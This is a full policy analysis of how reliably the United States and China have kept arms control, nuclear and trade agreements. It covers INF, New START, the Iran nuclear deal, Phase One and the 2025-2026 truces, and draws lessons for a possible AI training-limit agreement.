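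Defenders of the INF withdrawal argued more persuasively that two administrations had spent more than five years asking Moscow to comply, and that a treaty only one side obeys gives that side little protection. The Russian breach alone would probably have justified leaving. But the United States had publicly accused Russia of it four years before Trump reversed his own administration's policy, and competition with China plausibly explains part of the decision.

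On 18 August 2019, 16 days after leaving the INF Treaty, the United States tested a type of missile the treaty had banned, firing a cruise missile more than 500 kilometres from an island off California. It could test so soon because the Pentagon had begun research in 2017 that it says complied with the treaty. The test used the same family of launcher that Moscow had complained about in Romania, though the Pentagon said the Romanian launchers were configured differently.

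Deployment took much longer. The Pentagon had stationed none of these missiles in Asia by January 2021, according to FDD. In April 2024 the US Army took a launcher called Typhon to the Philippines for an exercise and left it there.

The Russian Foreign Ministry (2019) called the American withdrawal from the INF treaty "a grave mistake" and accused Washington of inventing the Russian violations. Putin said that Moscow would match any missiles the United States developed. He also proposed that neither side deploy them in Europe, but NATO dismissed this because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it announced that it no longer considered itself bound by its own moratorium on deploying such missiles.

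### The end of New START

New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. It took effect in 2011 for ten years, and in 2021 the two presidents extended it for five more, the only extension it allowed. Much of its verification stopped before it expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections ended with the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

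Neither government withdrew from New START. But Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits while the two sides negotiated, and Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial that sharply criticises Trump's decision. Trump said he would get a better agreement, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted one that included China.

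China refuses to join a new nuclear arms control agreement because its arsenal is much smaller. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had about 600 warheads, while the American military stockpile held about 3,700. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said in February that asking China to join at this stage was "neither fair nor reasonable", according to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement*. A retired general who once headed the treaty department of Russia's defence ministry told Newsweek that if China joined, Britain and France should too.

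After Xi's September visit to Washington, Trump again called for three-way talks, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026). On 19 November the three presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but no limits on weapons or steps towards them. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two make deep cuts first. China may be slightly more willing to negotiate, but it has probably not dropped the condition, because Trump told Fox News the same morning that the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons.

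China has also broken off talks. It met with the United States on nuclear arms control in November 2023, then declined to meet again, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. It could drop the new AI dialogue over an unrelated dispute just as easily.

### How Beijing reads the exits

On the day the United States left the INF Treaty, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Hua Chunying, said Washington was ignoring its international commitments to "unilaterally seek military and strategic edge". In June 2020 another spokesperson said the United States had "walked back on one commitment after another", according to Xinhua's *China slams US accusations in arms control report as 'absurd'* (2020). Around the same time Fu Cong, head of the ministry's arms control department, listed the American exits from the ABM and INF treaties, the Iran nuclear deal and the Open Skies Treaty as "glaring omissions"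 from the State Department's compliance review.

*Fact, Fiction in China's Critique of U.S. Arms Control*, from the American government-funded broadcaster VOA, judged that part of Fu's list misleading because it left out the American reasons for withdrawing, including Russian breaches. China's 2025 white paper on arms control also condemns the INF exit without mentioning the Russian missile. The compliance review covers only breaches, but Fu evidently counted leaving a treaty as a failure to keep a commitment, and Chinese negotiators might do the same when they judge an AI agreement.

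Unofficial Chinese opinion was more cynical. In *Why China Is Worried About the End of the INF Treaty*, Tong Zhao (2018), then an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment's centre in Beijing, reported often hearing there that Russia and the United States had both long been secretly preparing to leave the treaty. He wrote that many Chinese strategists saw arms control as power politics, not as a useful way to manage rivalry. They also took the American withdrawal as a sign that Washington was committed to competing with China, and feared that American missiles near China's coast would threaten its small nuclear arsenal. If such attitudes persist, good American conduct would not be enough to persuade Beijing to trust an AI agreement, because Chinese strategists would expect the agreement itself to be a manoeuvre.

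Beijing's complaint is also partly about losing an advantage. Carnegie Moscow Center described the INF Treaty as a security guarantee for China, which benefited from limits on Russia and the United States while accepting none. Tong Zhao made a similar point and urged Beijing to consider arms control of its own. At a briefing in March 2026, however, he said Beijing had little incentive to do so because American actions against Venezuela, Iran and Greenland had reduced the international pressure on China. Thomas Countryman, who chairs the Arms Control Association's board, said at the same briefing that he saw little initiative in Washington, Moscow or Beijing, and that each was mainly trying to blame the others.

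The United States broke no promise to China by leaving either treaty, and it gave the required notice both times. The ABM Treaty lasted almost 30 years and the INF Treaty 31, under presidents of both parties. An AI agreement that lasted as long would cover much of the halt that Scher and colleagues want. The withdrawals are stronger evidence that American policy can change quickly with a new president, or even within one presidency, as it did on the INF Treaty between December 2017 and October 2018.

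The withdrawals also show a weakness of two-party treaties, which do not bind other countries that may worry one of the parties. Bush left the ABM Treaty because of countries such as North Korea, and Trump cited China when he left the INF Treaty. Trump's administration also wanted China in any successor to New START. The United States or China could object to an AI agreement between them for the same reason if developers in a third country came close to its limit, so other countries with large stocks of chips would need to join early.

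### What six months' notice would be worth

Six months' notice was fairly generous because missiles take years to build and deploy. The United States put its first interceptors in silos two years after leaving the ABM Treaty, and its first launcher reached the Philippines more than four years after it left the INF Treaty, so neither rival faced a sudden change when the treaty ended.

AI would give much less warning, because a training run takes only months and by late 2026 the best Chinese models are a few months behind the best American ones. A notice period about as long as that gap would not work like a head start, because the limits would stay in force until the last day and neither side could use those months to train a forbidden model. Both could prepare data, staff and plans, and then start training at the same time.

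Notice of withdrawal would therefore spare China a surprise but would not close its gap with the United States. If Washington left while American companies were ahead, Chinese companies would begin the new race a few months behind. If China left, the United States would keep any remaining lead, but several years of halted work might have erased it, since knowledge spreads and experienced staff move on. In that case, the side that had prepared better would win. The United States tested a missile 16 days after leaving the INF Treaty, relying on two years of lawful preparation. A government planning to leave an AI agreement could likewise prepare before it announced anything.

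A country can also get less warning than a treaty's notice period suggests. In December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach of the INF Treaty and said that the United States would suspend its obligations in 60 days. On 2 February 2019 it did so, and gave its six months' notice of withdrawal the same day. In March the Pentagon said it would begin making missile parts that the treaty would have prohibited before the suspension. Russia therefore had 60 days' formal warning before the United States stopped considering itself bound, though Trump had announced in October that he intended to withdraw. Under an AI agreement with six months' notice, an American president could accuse China of secret training and suspend American obligations without waiting out the notice period. Beijing could do the same, and no court would judge either accusation.

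Still, withdrawing with some warning is much better than testing missiles without any, as Russia did. Its tests began six years before the United States publicly accused it, and a secret AI programme would need far less time to overtake a rival. After an open withdrawal, the other government would at least know to prepare, and the inspectors could stay until the notice expired.

A better withdrawal clause for AI would require at least a year's notice, keep inspections going during that time, and make governments disclose any preparations for restarting. It could also set a minimum waiting period before a party suspends its obligations over an alleged breach. The waiting period would be the hardest part to negotiate, because a government that believed its rival was already training a forbidden model would have to keep its own chips idle while the rival finished.

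## American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal

In May 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. The exit is more direct evidence than the ABM and INF withdrawals for the fear that a state can comply, prove it and still lose what the other side promised. China was a party to the agreement, and the American sanctions that followed reached Chinese companies too.

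### The bargain of 2015

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of 14 July 2015 was an agreement between Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It dealt mainly with uranium enrichment, in which machines called centrifuges raise the share of the isotope uranium-235. Most power stations need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, a bomb needs about 90%, and the same machines can make both. Before the negotiations Iran had enriched to nearly 20%, and American officials estimated that it could produce enough material for one bomb within two or three months.

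The deal's full text is annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015). For 15 years, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium. For ten years it could enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, at its Natanz plant. It could not enrich uranium for 15 years at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. Iran had to cut its installed centrifuges by about two thirds, to 6,104, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015). It also had to fill the core vessel of an unfinished reactor at Arak with concrete, because the original design would have produced plutonium suitable for bombs.

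The agreement let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitor Iran's whole nuclear supply chain, including uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and key centrifuge parts for 20. The agency used electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, the dispute could last at most 24 days. Five of the agreement's eight participants could settle it by vote, so the five Western participants could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

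In return, the UN ended seven resolutions against Iran, and the EU reopened oil trade and banking with Iran. The United States stopped penalising foreign companies that bought Iranian oil or dealt with Iranian banks, but it kept its own embargo on most American trade with Iran, with exceptions for passenger aircraft, carpets and food. These changes took effect on 16 January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the steps it had agreed to.

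### An unsigned promise

The JCPOA was a political commitment. In November 2015, the US State Department wrote to Congress that it was "not a treaty or an executive agreement, and is not a signed document" (quoted in Weybrecht 2015, *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*). The department added that the deal's success would depend on verification and the American ability to restore sanctions, not on its legal form.

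The Security Council, including China, endorsed the agreement unanimously. Its resolution was partly binding but did not oblige the United States to lift its own sanctions. President Obama never sent the agreement to the Senate, where he lacked the votes for a treaty. He suspended the sanctions with waivers that existing laws allowed. These expired unless the president renewed them every few months, so a successor could end American participation by not renewing them.

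Iran had warning that the United States might withdraw. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators wrote to its leaders that the next president could revoke the agreement "with the stroke of a pen" (Jaffer 2019, *Elements of Its Own Demise*). That September the House voted against the agreement by 269 to 162, and 58 senators opposed it, two short of the 60 needed to force a final vote.

### Why the United States left

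In its quarterly reports, the IAEA found that Iran was within the limits on enrichment level, stockpile and centrifuges. Iran's main lapses came in 2016, when it twice held slightly more than 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use, and then shipped out the excess. The Trump administration certified to Congress in April and July 2017 that Iran was complying. In October it refused to renew the certification, mainly because it judged the sanctions relief out of proportion to what Iran had given up. Trump announced the withdrawal on 8 May 2018. Eight months later his CIA director, Gina Haspel, told senators that Iran was still technically in compliance.

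Trump's most serious objection was that the limits would expire. The cap on centrifuges would have ended in January 2026 and the caps on enrichment and stockpile in January 2031, after which Iran could have built a large enrichment industry. This was a weakness, but leaving the deal did not extend the limits, and Iran exceeded the most important ones in 2019.

He also objected to Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon, neither of which the agreement covered. Resolution 2231 only called on Iran to refrain from work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons, whereas an earlier resolution had prohibited such work. Iran's conduct in both areas may have made the agreement a poor bargain for Washington, but it did not violate it.

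Opponents of the deal had a better argument about Iran's honesty. A week before the withdrawal, Israel revealed documents from an Iranian archive on weapons research, most of it from before 2004, and inspectors later found traces of uranium at places that Iran had never declared. Inspectors could verify that Iran was keeping the deal's limits, but Iran had not given them a truthful account of its past nuclear work.

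The JCPOA gave a commission of the participants, and then their foreign ministers, about a month in total to resolve a complaint, and an advisory panel could give an opinion. The United States left the deal without using this procedure.

### Sanctions on other countries' companies

The United States restored its sanctions in two stages, in August and November 2018. The most powerful were secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for dealing with a country under sanctions, even if no American is involved. A refinery in Asia that bought Iranian oil could lose access to American banks, and so to most business in dollars.

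Few large companies would take that risk. The French oil company Total left an Iranian gas project in August 2018, although France still supported the agreement. The EU forbade European companies to comply with the American sanctions and created a payments channel for trade with Iran, but most companies preferred to keep their American business, and the channel handled almost no trade. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to a few hundred thousand at their lowest.

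The Chinese state oil company CNPC left the same gas project in 2019, and the Bank of Kunlun, which had handled much of China's trade with Iran, cut back its Iranian business. The United States let China buy Iranian oil under a temporary exemption that ended in May 2019. That July it put sanctions on Zhuhai Zhenrong, a state-owned oil trader, and in September on two tanker subsidiaries of COSCO, the Chinese shipping group.

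The COSCO sanctions raised the price of hiring tankers worldwide, and in January 2020 the United States lifted the sanctions on the larger subsidiary. Smaller Chinese refineries with little American business later bought most of Iran's oil exports, and from March 2025 the United States also sanctioned several of them. China regards these sanctions as an unlawful extension of American law, since no UN resolution then prohibited the purchases.

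### From the limits to the war

Iran kept to the main limits for about a year after the American exit, while it waited for Europe to make up for the lost trade. In July 2019 it exceeded both the 300 kg and the 3.67% limits, and in November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. It raised enrichment to 20% in January 2021, and that February it stopped giving inspectors the additional access it had granted under the agreement. In April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching to 60%.

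Iranian officials said these steps were lawful. The JCPOA records Iran's statement that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". The American exit probably caused the first breaches, since Iran had held back for a year before them. The exit explains the later breaches less well, because Joe Biden took office in January 2021 wanting to return to the agreement, and Iran had no convincing civilian need for uranium enriched to 60%.

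Talks on an American return to the deal began in Vienna in April 2021 and stalled in 2022. Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which Biden's negotiators said they could not legally give. It also reportedly wanted to keep its advanced centrifuges in the country, under seal, so that it could restart them quickly if the United States left. The sides also disagreed about American sanctions on Iran's Revolutionary Guards and about the undeclared sites.

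Trump's second administration opened its own negotiations with Iran in April 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, the inspection duties it owes under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China voted against the finding. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the scheduled sixth round of talks. The United States joined on 22 June by bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The fighting lasted 12 days in all.

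### How the UN sanctions came back

The JCPOA's negotiators expected that a permanent member of the Security Council might use its veto to shield Iran, so they included a rule known as snapback. Under Resolution 2231, any participant could notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If it adopted none, the old sanctions returned automatically. Because a veto could only block the resolution keeping sanctions lifted, it could not protect Iran.

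In August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to use snapback to restore UN sanctions on Iran. The resolution did still list it as a participant, and it argued that this gave it the right to do so. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members rejected the claim, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. Iran's earlier compliance therefore still had some value, because it helped to isolate Washington diplomatically, but it did not bring back the oil trade.

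By 2025 Iran had lost that protection. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany invoked snapback, citing Iran's stockpile and the lack of inspections. The resolution, and with it the right to invoke snapback, was due to expire seven weeks later. On 19 September only four Security Council members, including China and Russia, voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

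China and Russia declared the move legally void. They argued that the three European countries had skipped the complaints procedure and had failed to meet their own commitments after 2018. The argument has some force, but China had voted in 2015 for a mechanism that no veto could stop, and it refused to recognise the result the first time that mechanism took effect. An AI agreement with a similar rule could formally restore penalties but still depend on each power to apply them.

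### Inspections and talks in late 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The sides agreed a ceasefire on 8 April. In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, which gave them 60 days to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that a dispute arose within days, when Iran said inspectors could return only after a final agreement. By the deadline in August the two governments were further apart than when they signed, according to Arab News' *With 60-day deadline for an Iran peace deal expiring, things remain deadlocked* (2026). Iran had not reopened the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States had not lifted its naval blockade, though the memorandum provided for both.

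Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors have not been able to check the stockpile since the strikes, and in the latest quarter they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of Iran's newest enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council.

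Iran told IAEA members in November that the attacks had caused the standoff, and that it had no guarantee the United States would not use inspectors' findings to choose new targets. Western governments accused it of stonewalling. Iran has a reason to hide the stockpile, but its fear is also reasonable, since the United States sits on the IAEA's board and has bombed sites that inspectors used to visit.

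Neither side has closed off talks. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the June memorandum could still serve as a basis for negotiation, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). He also said that Iran does not trust the United States, which would have to meet Iran's seven demands or first take steps to build confidence, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026).

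### Whether a stronger agreement would have held

Defenders of American reliability can reply that the JCPOA was unusually easy to leave because of its legal form, Iran's weakness and the limited consequences the United States faced for leaving.

Jaffer argues that the Obama administration's decision to make the deal a political commitment, despite opposition from majorities in both houses of Congress, "sapped the deal of its legitimacy" and made it easier for Trump to withdraw. He thinks foreign governments that want a lasting agreement with the United States should ask for a treaty. Jaffer is not a neutral judge, since he was the chief architect of the law that made Obama submit the deal to Congress for review. Weybrecht had similarly concluded in 2015 that the next president would "stand on solid legal ground" in repudiating the deal.

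Making the JCPOA a treaty would probably have helped it last, but only to a limited extent. The Senate had consented to both the ABM and INF treaties, and presidents left them anyway. The United States also had a binding friendship treaty with Iran, signed in 1955. On 3 October 2018 the International Court of Justice relied on that treaty to order the United States to exempt food, medicine and aircraft safety parts from the new sanctions, and the United States announced the same day that it would end the treaty. Obama avoided submitting the JCPOA to the Senate partly because most senators opposed it, and their opposition would have made any version of the agreement fragile.

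Iran's weakness mattered more. The United States traded very little with Iran, so restoring sanctions cost Americans almost nothing at first. Iranians and European and Asian companies bore the losses. Iran could retaliate by enriching uranium, but that took years to become dangerous. It could also close the Strait of Hormuz, as it has since the war began. An Iranian naval commander puts traffic there at five or six ships a day, down from more than 3,600 a month, or about 120 a day. If Trump had expected the closure in 2018, he might have hesitated, though he might also have thought a war unlikely.

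### What applies to China

The AI announcements of 2026 have the same legal form as the JCPOA, so a later president could drop them as easily as Trump dropped that deal. If Congress opposed a stricter agreement, China would have good reason to doubt that the agreement would outlast the president who made it.

Unlike Iran, China has nuclear weapons, trades with the United States on a huge scale and controls most of the world's supply of refined rare earths, so it could retaliate within days if the United States withdrew from an AI agreement. The COSCO case suggests that American officials take such consequences into account, since they reversed sanctions on a large Chinese company within months, although they had also just signed a trade deal with Beijing.

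Whether the United States would lose enough by leaving an AI agreement to deter it from doing so depends on the terms. If both sides had only agreed to stop training above a limit, an American exit would free Chinese developers too, and a president would have to expect a race. That would deter a president who feared the race, but not one who was confident of winning it. China would be in a much worse position if its reward were access to advanced American chips. Washington could stop the supply with a licensing decision while China's models and data centres stayed under inspection, and it could press Dutch and Japanese suppliers of chipmaking equipment to stop their sales too, much as it pressed European companies over Iran. Beijing would be safer if it could respond to an American exit by withdrawing something of its own, such as its restraint in training.

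Two details of the Iranian case would be useful to the drafters of an AI agreement. The first is that American compliance would lapse unless a president kept renewing a waiver. An AI agreement should instead continue unless a party decides to leave. The second is that Iran asked to keep its centrifuges under seal, so that it could restart them if the other side left. Scher and colleagues would similarly leave most existing chips under monitoring, so either side could restart if the other left. Keeping the chips also makes a sudden breakout easier, which was the Western objection to sealed centrifuges.

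Iran's complaint about targeting would be harder to answer. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, inspectors would know where nearly every large stock of chips was. An American air strike on Chinese data centres is far less likely than one on Isfahan, because China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but the same information would help saboteurs and hackers. Chinese officials have watched the United States bomb sites that Iran had opened to inspectors, and they could reasonably ask who would see the list of locations.

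## The Phase One trade deal and the truces that followed

China and the United States can seriously harm each other's economies, whereas Iran could not seriously harm the American economy in 2018. Their trade agreements are therefore a better guide than the Iran nuclear deal to how they would behave under a shared limit. The largest, the Phase One agreement of 2020, set China an enormous purchase target, which it missed. The truces of 2025 and 2026 promised much less. They broke down twice in 2025, and both times the two governments repaired them.

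### What China agreed to buy

Trump began raising tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, and China answered with tariffs of its own. The two governments signed Phase One on 15 January 2020 to stop the escalation. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than at 2017 levels, for a total of $502.4 billion.

China bought $288.8 billion of US exports, or 57% of what it had committed to buy in 2020 and 2021. That was $13.6 billion less than it would have bought in two years at the 2017 level (Bown 2022, *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*). Farm exports reached 83% of their target, manufactured goods 59%, services 52% and energy 37%. Soybean exports recovered to their level before the trade war but still fell more than 30% short of their target. Aircraft exports did worst, reaching 18% of theirs.

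Chinese officials blame the shortfall on the pandemic, the recession and disrupted supply chains. This explanation is sound for services, since tourism and business travel to the United States fell by 90% in 2020. It is weaker for goods, because China's total imports held steady in 2020 and rose by 31% in 2021. Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, thinks the pandemic was only one cause. Airlines had grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes, and carmakers such as Tesla had moved production for Chinese customers out of the United States to avoid Chinese tariffs. In the month of the signing, American energy companies reportedly told the Trump administration that they lacked the capacity to fill China's orders. Bown concludes that agreeing to such a target showed "some degree of bad faith on both sides".

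The text also gave Beijing a defence, because it said that China would buy at market prices and for commercial reasons. China's promise to leave the decisions to buyers may conflict with its promise to buy a total amount.

### The rules China changed and the penalty nobody used

China did better at changing its rules. In 2020 it removed the limits on foreign ownership of securities, futures and life insurance companies, and it amended its patent law to lengthen some drug patents. In October 2020 the Trump administration reported that China had carried out at least 50 of its 57 technical commitments on farm trade, such as recognising American food safety inspections. Beijing had announced much of the financial opening before the deal, so Phase One at most sped it up. Bown found no immediate gain in American sales of financial services, but he would keep these parts of the agreement.

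Phase One had an enforcement chapter but no panel or arbitrator. A complaint went up from working officials to the US Trade Representative and a Chinese vice premier. If they could not agree, the complaining side could suspend an obligation or impose a proportionate penalty, such as a tariff. If the other side thought the complaining side had acted in bad faith, its only remedy was to leave the agreement on 60 days' notice.

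There is no public record of Washington imposing a penalty under this chapter. The most likely reason is that most Chinese goods already faced American tariffs, so another would have raised costs for American importers and put the truce at risk. USTR (2025) opened an investigation into China's compliance only on 24 October 2025, almost four years after the purchase deadline and six days before Trump was due to meet Xi. It used Section 301 of the American trade law, and the law firm Baker Botts (2025) pointed out that the notice did not mention the agreement's own dispute procedure. The timing suggests the investigation was partly a bargaining tool.

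### Geneva and London, 2025

In April 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China raised its own to 125%. China also began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers in the United States and Europe soon warned that they might have to stop production.

The two sides met in Geneva and issued one agreed text on 12 May, which both governments published. By 14 May, each would suspend 24 percentage points of its tariff for 90 days, keep the remaining 10% and cancel the later increases. According to the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), China would also suspend or lift the non-tariff countermeasures it had "taken against the United States" since 2 April.

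Both sides cut their tariffs on time, but China's rare earth exports remained slow. On 30 May Trump accused China of totally violating the agreement. China's commerce ministry denied it and accused Washington of undermining the deal by warning companies worldwide against Huawei's AI chips, halting sales of chip-design software and revoking Chinese students' visas. Neither side identified a clear breach. The Geneva text did not mention chips, software or visas. China's licensing rules applied to exports to every country, so Beijing could argue that they were not a measure "against the United States", though the United States was plainly the reason for them.

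Negotiators repaired the deal in London on 9 and 10 June. China would process export applications under its own laws, and the United States would lift several measures against Chinese companies. Neither government published the full text, according to TechRepublic's *Trump Declares Rare Earth Deal With China a ‘GREAT’ Win*. By early July the United States had let sales of chip-design software and ethane resume. That month it also allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, an AI chip it had blocked in April on security grounds. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of the bargain over magnets.

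Until then, American officials had mostly described chip controls as a national security matter, not open to negotiation. In London, Beijing learned that it could get at least some of them lifted by offering concessions in return.

### Busan, 2025

In August the two governments extended the tariff suspension for another 90 days. On 29 September the US Commerce Department announced the Affiliates Rule, which applied its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. The rule would have extended the restrictions to about 20,000 companies, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, quoted by the Taipei Times (2025). Chinese officials complained that the rule came only two weeks after friendly talks in Madrid. On 9 October China announced much wider controls on rare earths, which would have covered some products made abroad with Chinese material. Trump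 threatened an additional 100% tariff.

Trump and Xi settled this in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, on terms that their negotiators had reached in Kuala Lumpur. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls for a year. Each also suspended its measures against the other's shipping. The United States halved the 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* judged that the deal only returned the two countries to where they had stood before September. The Council on Foreign Relations thought that Xi had won a tariff cut and the pause on the Affiliates Rule "without giving up anything meaningful in return".

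The two governments published different accounts. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would buy at least 12 million tonnes of soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. China would also issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, which the White House calls "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023". MOFCOM mentioned "expanding agricultural product trade" but gave no quantity. It promised to suspend only the controls of 9 October and did not mention general licences.

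Later events matched the Chinese account on rare earths. The United States paused the Affiliates Rule on 10 November, and China called this an important step. But China's licensing rules of April 2025 were still in force in May 2026, according to *White House gets small rare earth win*, a Reuters report carried by Aaj TV. Licences were reaching carmakers and electronics companies, while buyers with possible military uses waited. American aerospace and chip companies were short of yttrium and scandium. Chinese exports to the United States of indium, a metal used in optical chips for data centres, had fallen by 77% in 14 months.

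China did roughly what the White House had announced on soybeans. Bessent said in January 2026 that China had bought the first 12 million tonnes, a few weeks late. The yearly target is 25 million tonnes, and China bought about 27 million tonnes of American soybeans in 2024, so meeting it would only return purchases to normal, whereas Phase One required far more than normal. The first full year ends this month, and China has not confirmed the target.

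### Beijing and Washington, 2026

In February 2026, the Supreme Court removed the legal basis for the emergency tariffs that Washington had been trading away since Geneva. China then had to worry about what would replace them. When Trump visited Beijing in May, Chinese officials asked that American tariffs stay at or below the level agreed in Kuala Lumpur, and later that month a commerce ministry spokesperson said he hoped the United States would "honor its commitments", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to work out tariff deal arrangements and implement soon* (2026).

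The two governments' accounts of the Beijing summit differed again. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), China would buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year until 2028, on top of soybeans, and would address shortages of rare earths. In its first summary, the Chinese ministry gave no purchase total, left out rare earths and said the two sides were still discussing details. Four days later, a Chinese official defended the country's mineral controls as lawful. Both governments confirmed that China would buy 200 Boeing aircraft, but only China's account included an American guarantee of engines and spare parts. The two governments also agreed to set up a Board of Trade and discuss lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each side.

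Gabriel Wildau of the advisory firm Teneo, quoted in Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026), called the inconsistencies minor and thought China wanted its purchases to look like a response to real demand. The ambiguity lets each leader claim success at home. But if China buys $12 billion of farm goods, Washington can call this a broken promise and Beijing can truthfully say it never published one. When reporters asked MOFCOM (2026) in June how the aircraft and farm purchases were going, it gave no quantities.

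Xi's visit to Washington in September extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, and produced an arrangement on the $30 billion of tariff cuts. The White House also said that China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and that the two sides were working to return rare earth shipments to "appropriate levels", ABC News reported. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the Chinese list of outcomes, includes the tariff cuts, the AI dialogue and incident channel, and two giant pandas for Atlanta, but not coal or rare earths.

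### New chip rules before Shenzhen

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department announced a new rule on advanced AI chips. Companies would need licences to export them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and data centre operators would need licences to offer large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. The department said Chinese companies could otherwise get around existing controls by renting chips in third countries (Ganglani 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction". Neither government's published account of the truce rules out new chip controls, so the announcement probably didn't violate the truce, but Beijing had reason to see it as pressure.

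The meeting went ahead anyway. According to Xinhua, the two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, and the Chinese account gives no trade figures. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) reported no tariff changes. Before the meeting, Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers", according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The Board of Trade had met for the first time, by video, on 13 November.

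The truce still expires on 10 January. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Ganglani that the two sides might negotiate up to the deadline. Trump and Xi expect to meet once more before then, at the G20 summit in Florida.

### Why the small exchanges have held

The tariff cuts and the paired suspensions have held best. Both sides acted at nearly the same time, and importers could see within days whether each had done its part. Each side could also restore what it had given up with a single order. In October 2025, the threat of such a reversal brought both governments to an agreement in three weeks.

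Under Phase One, China committed to two years of purchases, which depended on thousands of buyers and on events such as the grounding of an aircraft. The United States kept most of its tariffs rather than lifting them in stages as China's purchases grew. By the end of 2020 China had bought 59% of that year's target, and Washington had no easy way to respond.

Rare earths fall somewhere in between, and they have caused the longest-running complaint. An official who delays a licence can always say that the paperwork is incomplete. American companies know they are short of yttrium, but they cannot show whether Beijing ordered the delay. Visa had the same problem during its long wait for a licence.

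The truces are weaker evidence of reliability than their survival suggests. They lasted two months, 90 days or a year at a time and mostly required each side to stop doing something it had only just started. They also depend on each side being able to hurt the other. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* predicts that China will keep its leverage until other countries build their own mines and refineries, which the United States is now paying for. China is also trying to make its own advanced chips. Whichever country succeeds first will have less reason to keep the truce.

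### Matched steps for AI

The failure of Phase One is fairly weak evidence about a cap on training. A pandemic could cause China to miss a purchase target, but it could not make a developer train a model above 10^24 FLOP. Phase One is a better warning about the vaguer promises that might accompany a cap, such as sharing the benefits of AI or spending a fixed sum on safety research.

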